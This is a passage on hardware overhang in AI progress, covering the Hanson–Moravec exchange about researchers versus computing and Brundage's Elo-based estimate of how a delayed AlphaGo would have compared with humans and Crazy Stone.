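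Hanson (1998) pointed out in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that if progress depends on how much computing each researcher has, funders could, oddly, speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a simple model in which computing halves in price every year and 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers achieve human-level AI in year 20. If the same money pays for only ten researchers with far better machines, the hardware is ready in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Cheap hardware therefore also matters because it lets more people experiment, which a calculation based on a single training run leaves out.

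### What a later start would have changed

The overhang model predicts that the later a method arrives, the larger the jump will be. In 2016, Brundage suggested something similar about Go. If DeepMind had begun the same project 10 or 20 years later, he wrote, hardware might have taken the program from amateur to superhuman "in one leap". Ten or 20 years earlier, the same algorithms would probably not have been enough for a superhuman program.

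In AlphaGo's hardware study, each doubling of the hardware used during games beyond eight GPUs added about 54 Elo points. As a rough estimate, twenty more years of hardware growth, at one doubling every two years, would add 540 points to the 3,140 of the version that beat Fan Hui, for a total of 3,680. Brundage put Lee Sedol at around 3,500, so the first public version of AlphaGo could well have been stronger than the best human.

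But older programs would also have had 20 more years of hardware improvements. MoGo's results suggest a gain of up to 60 points per doubling of compute, which would raise Crazy Stone's rating from 1,929 to about 2,530. AlphaGo's lead would then be 1,150 points, slightly less than the real lead of 1,211. On these figures, a delay would change the jump's position relative to human players but wouldn't make it larger.

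The calculation covers only the hardware used during games, so it probably underestimates the effect of a delay. Cheaper computing would also have allowed more training, which greatly improved AlphaGo's successors but could not have improved Crazy Stone. A 20-year wait was unlikely, though, because Facebook's program and Zen were already improving quickly with neural networks by January 2016. Without DeepMind, the same progress would probably have come within a few years, in smaller steps.
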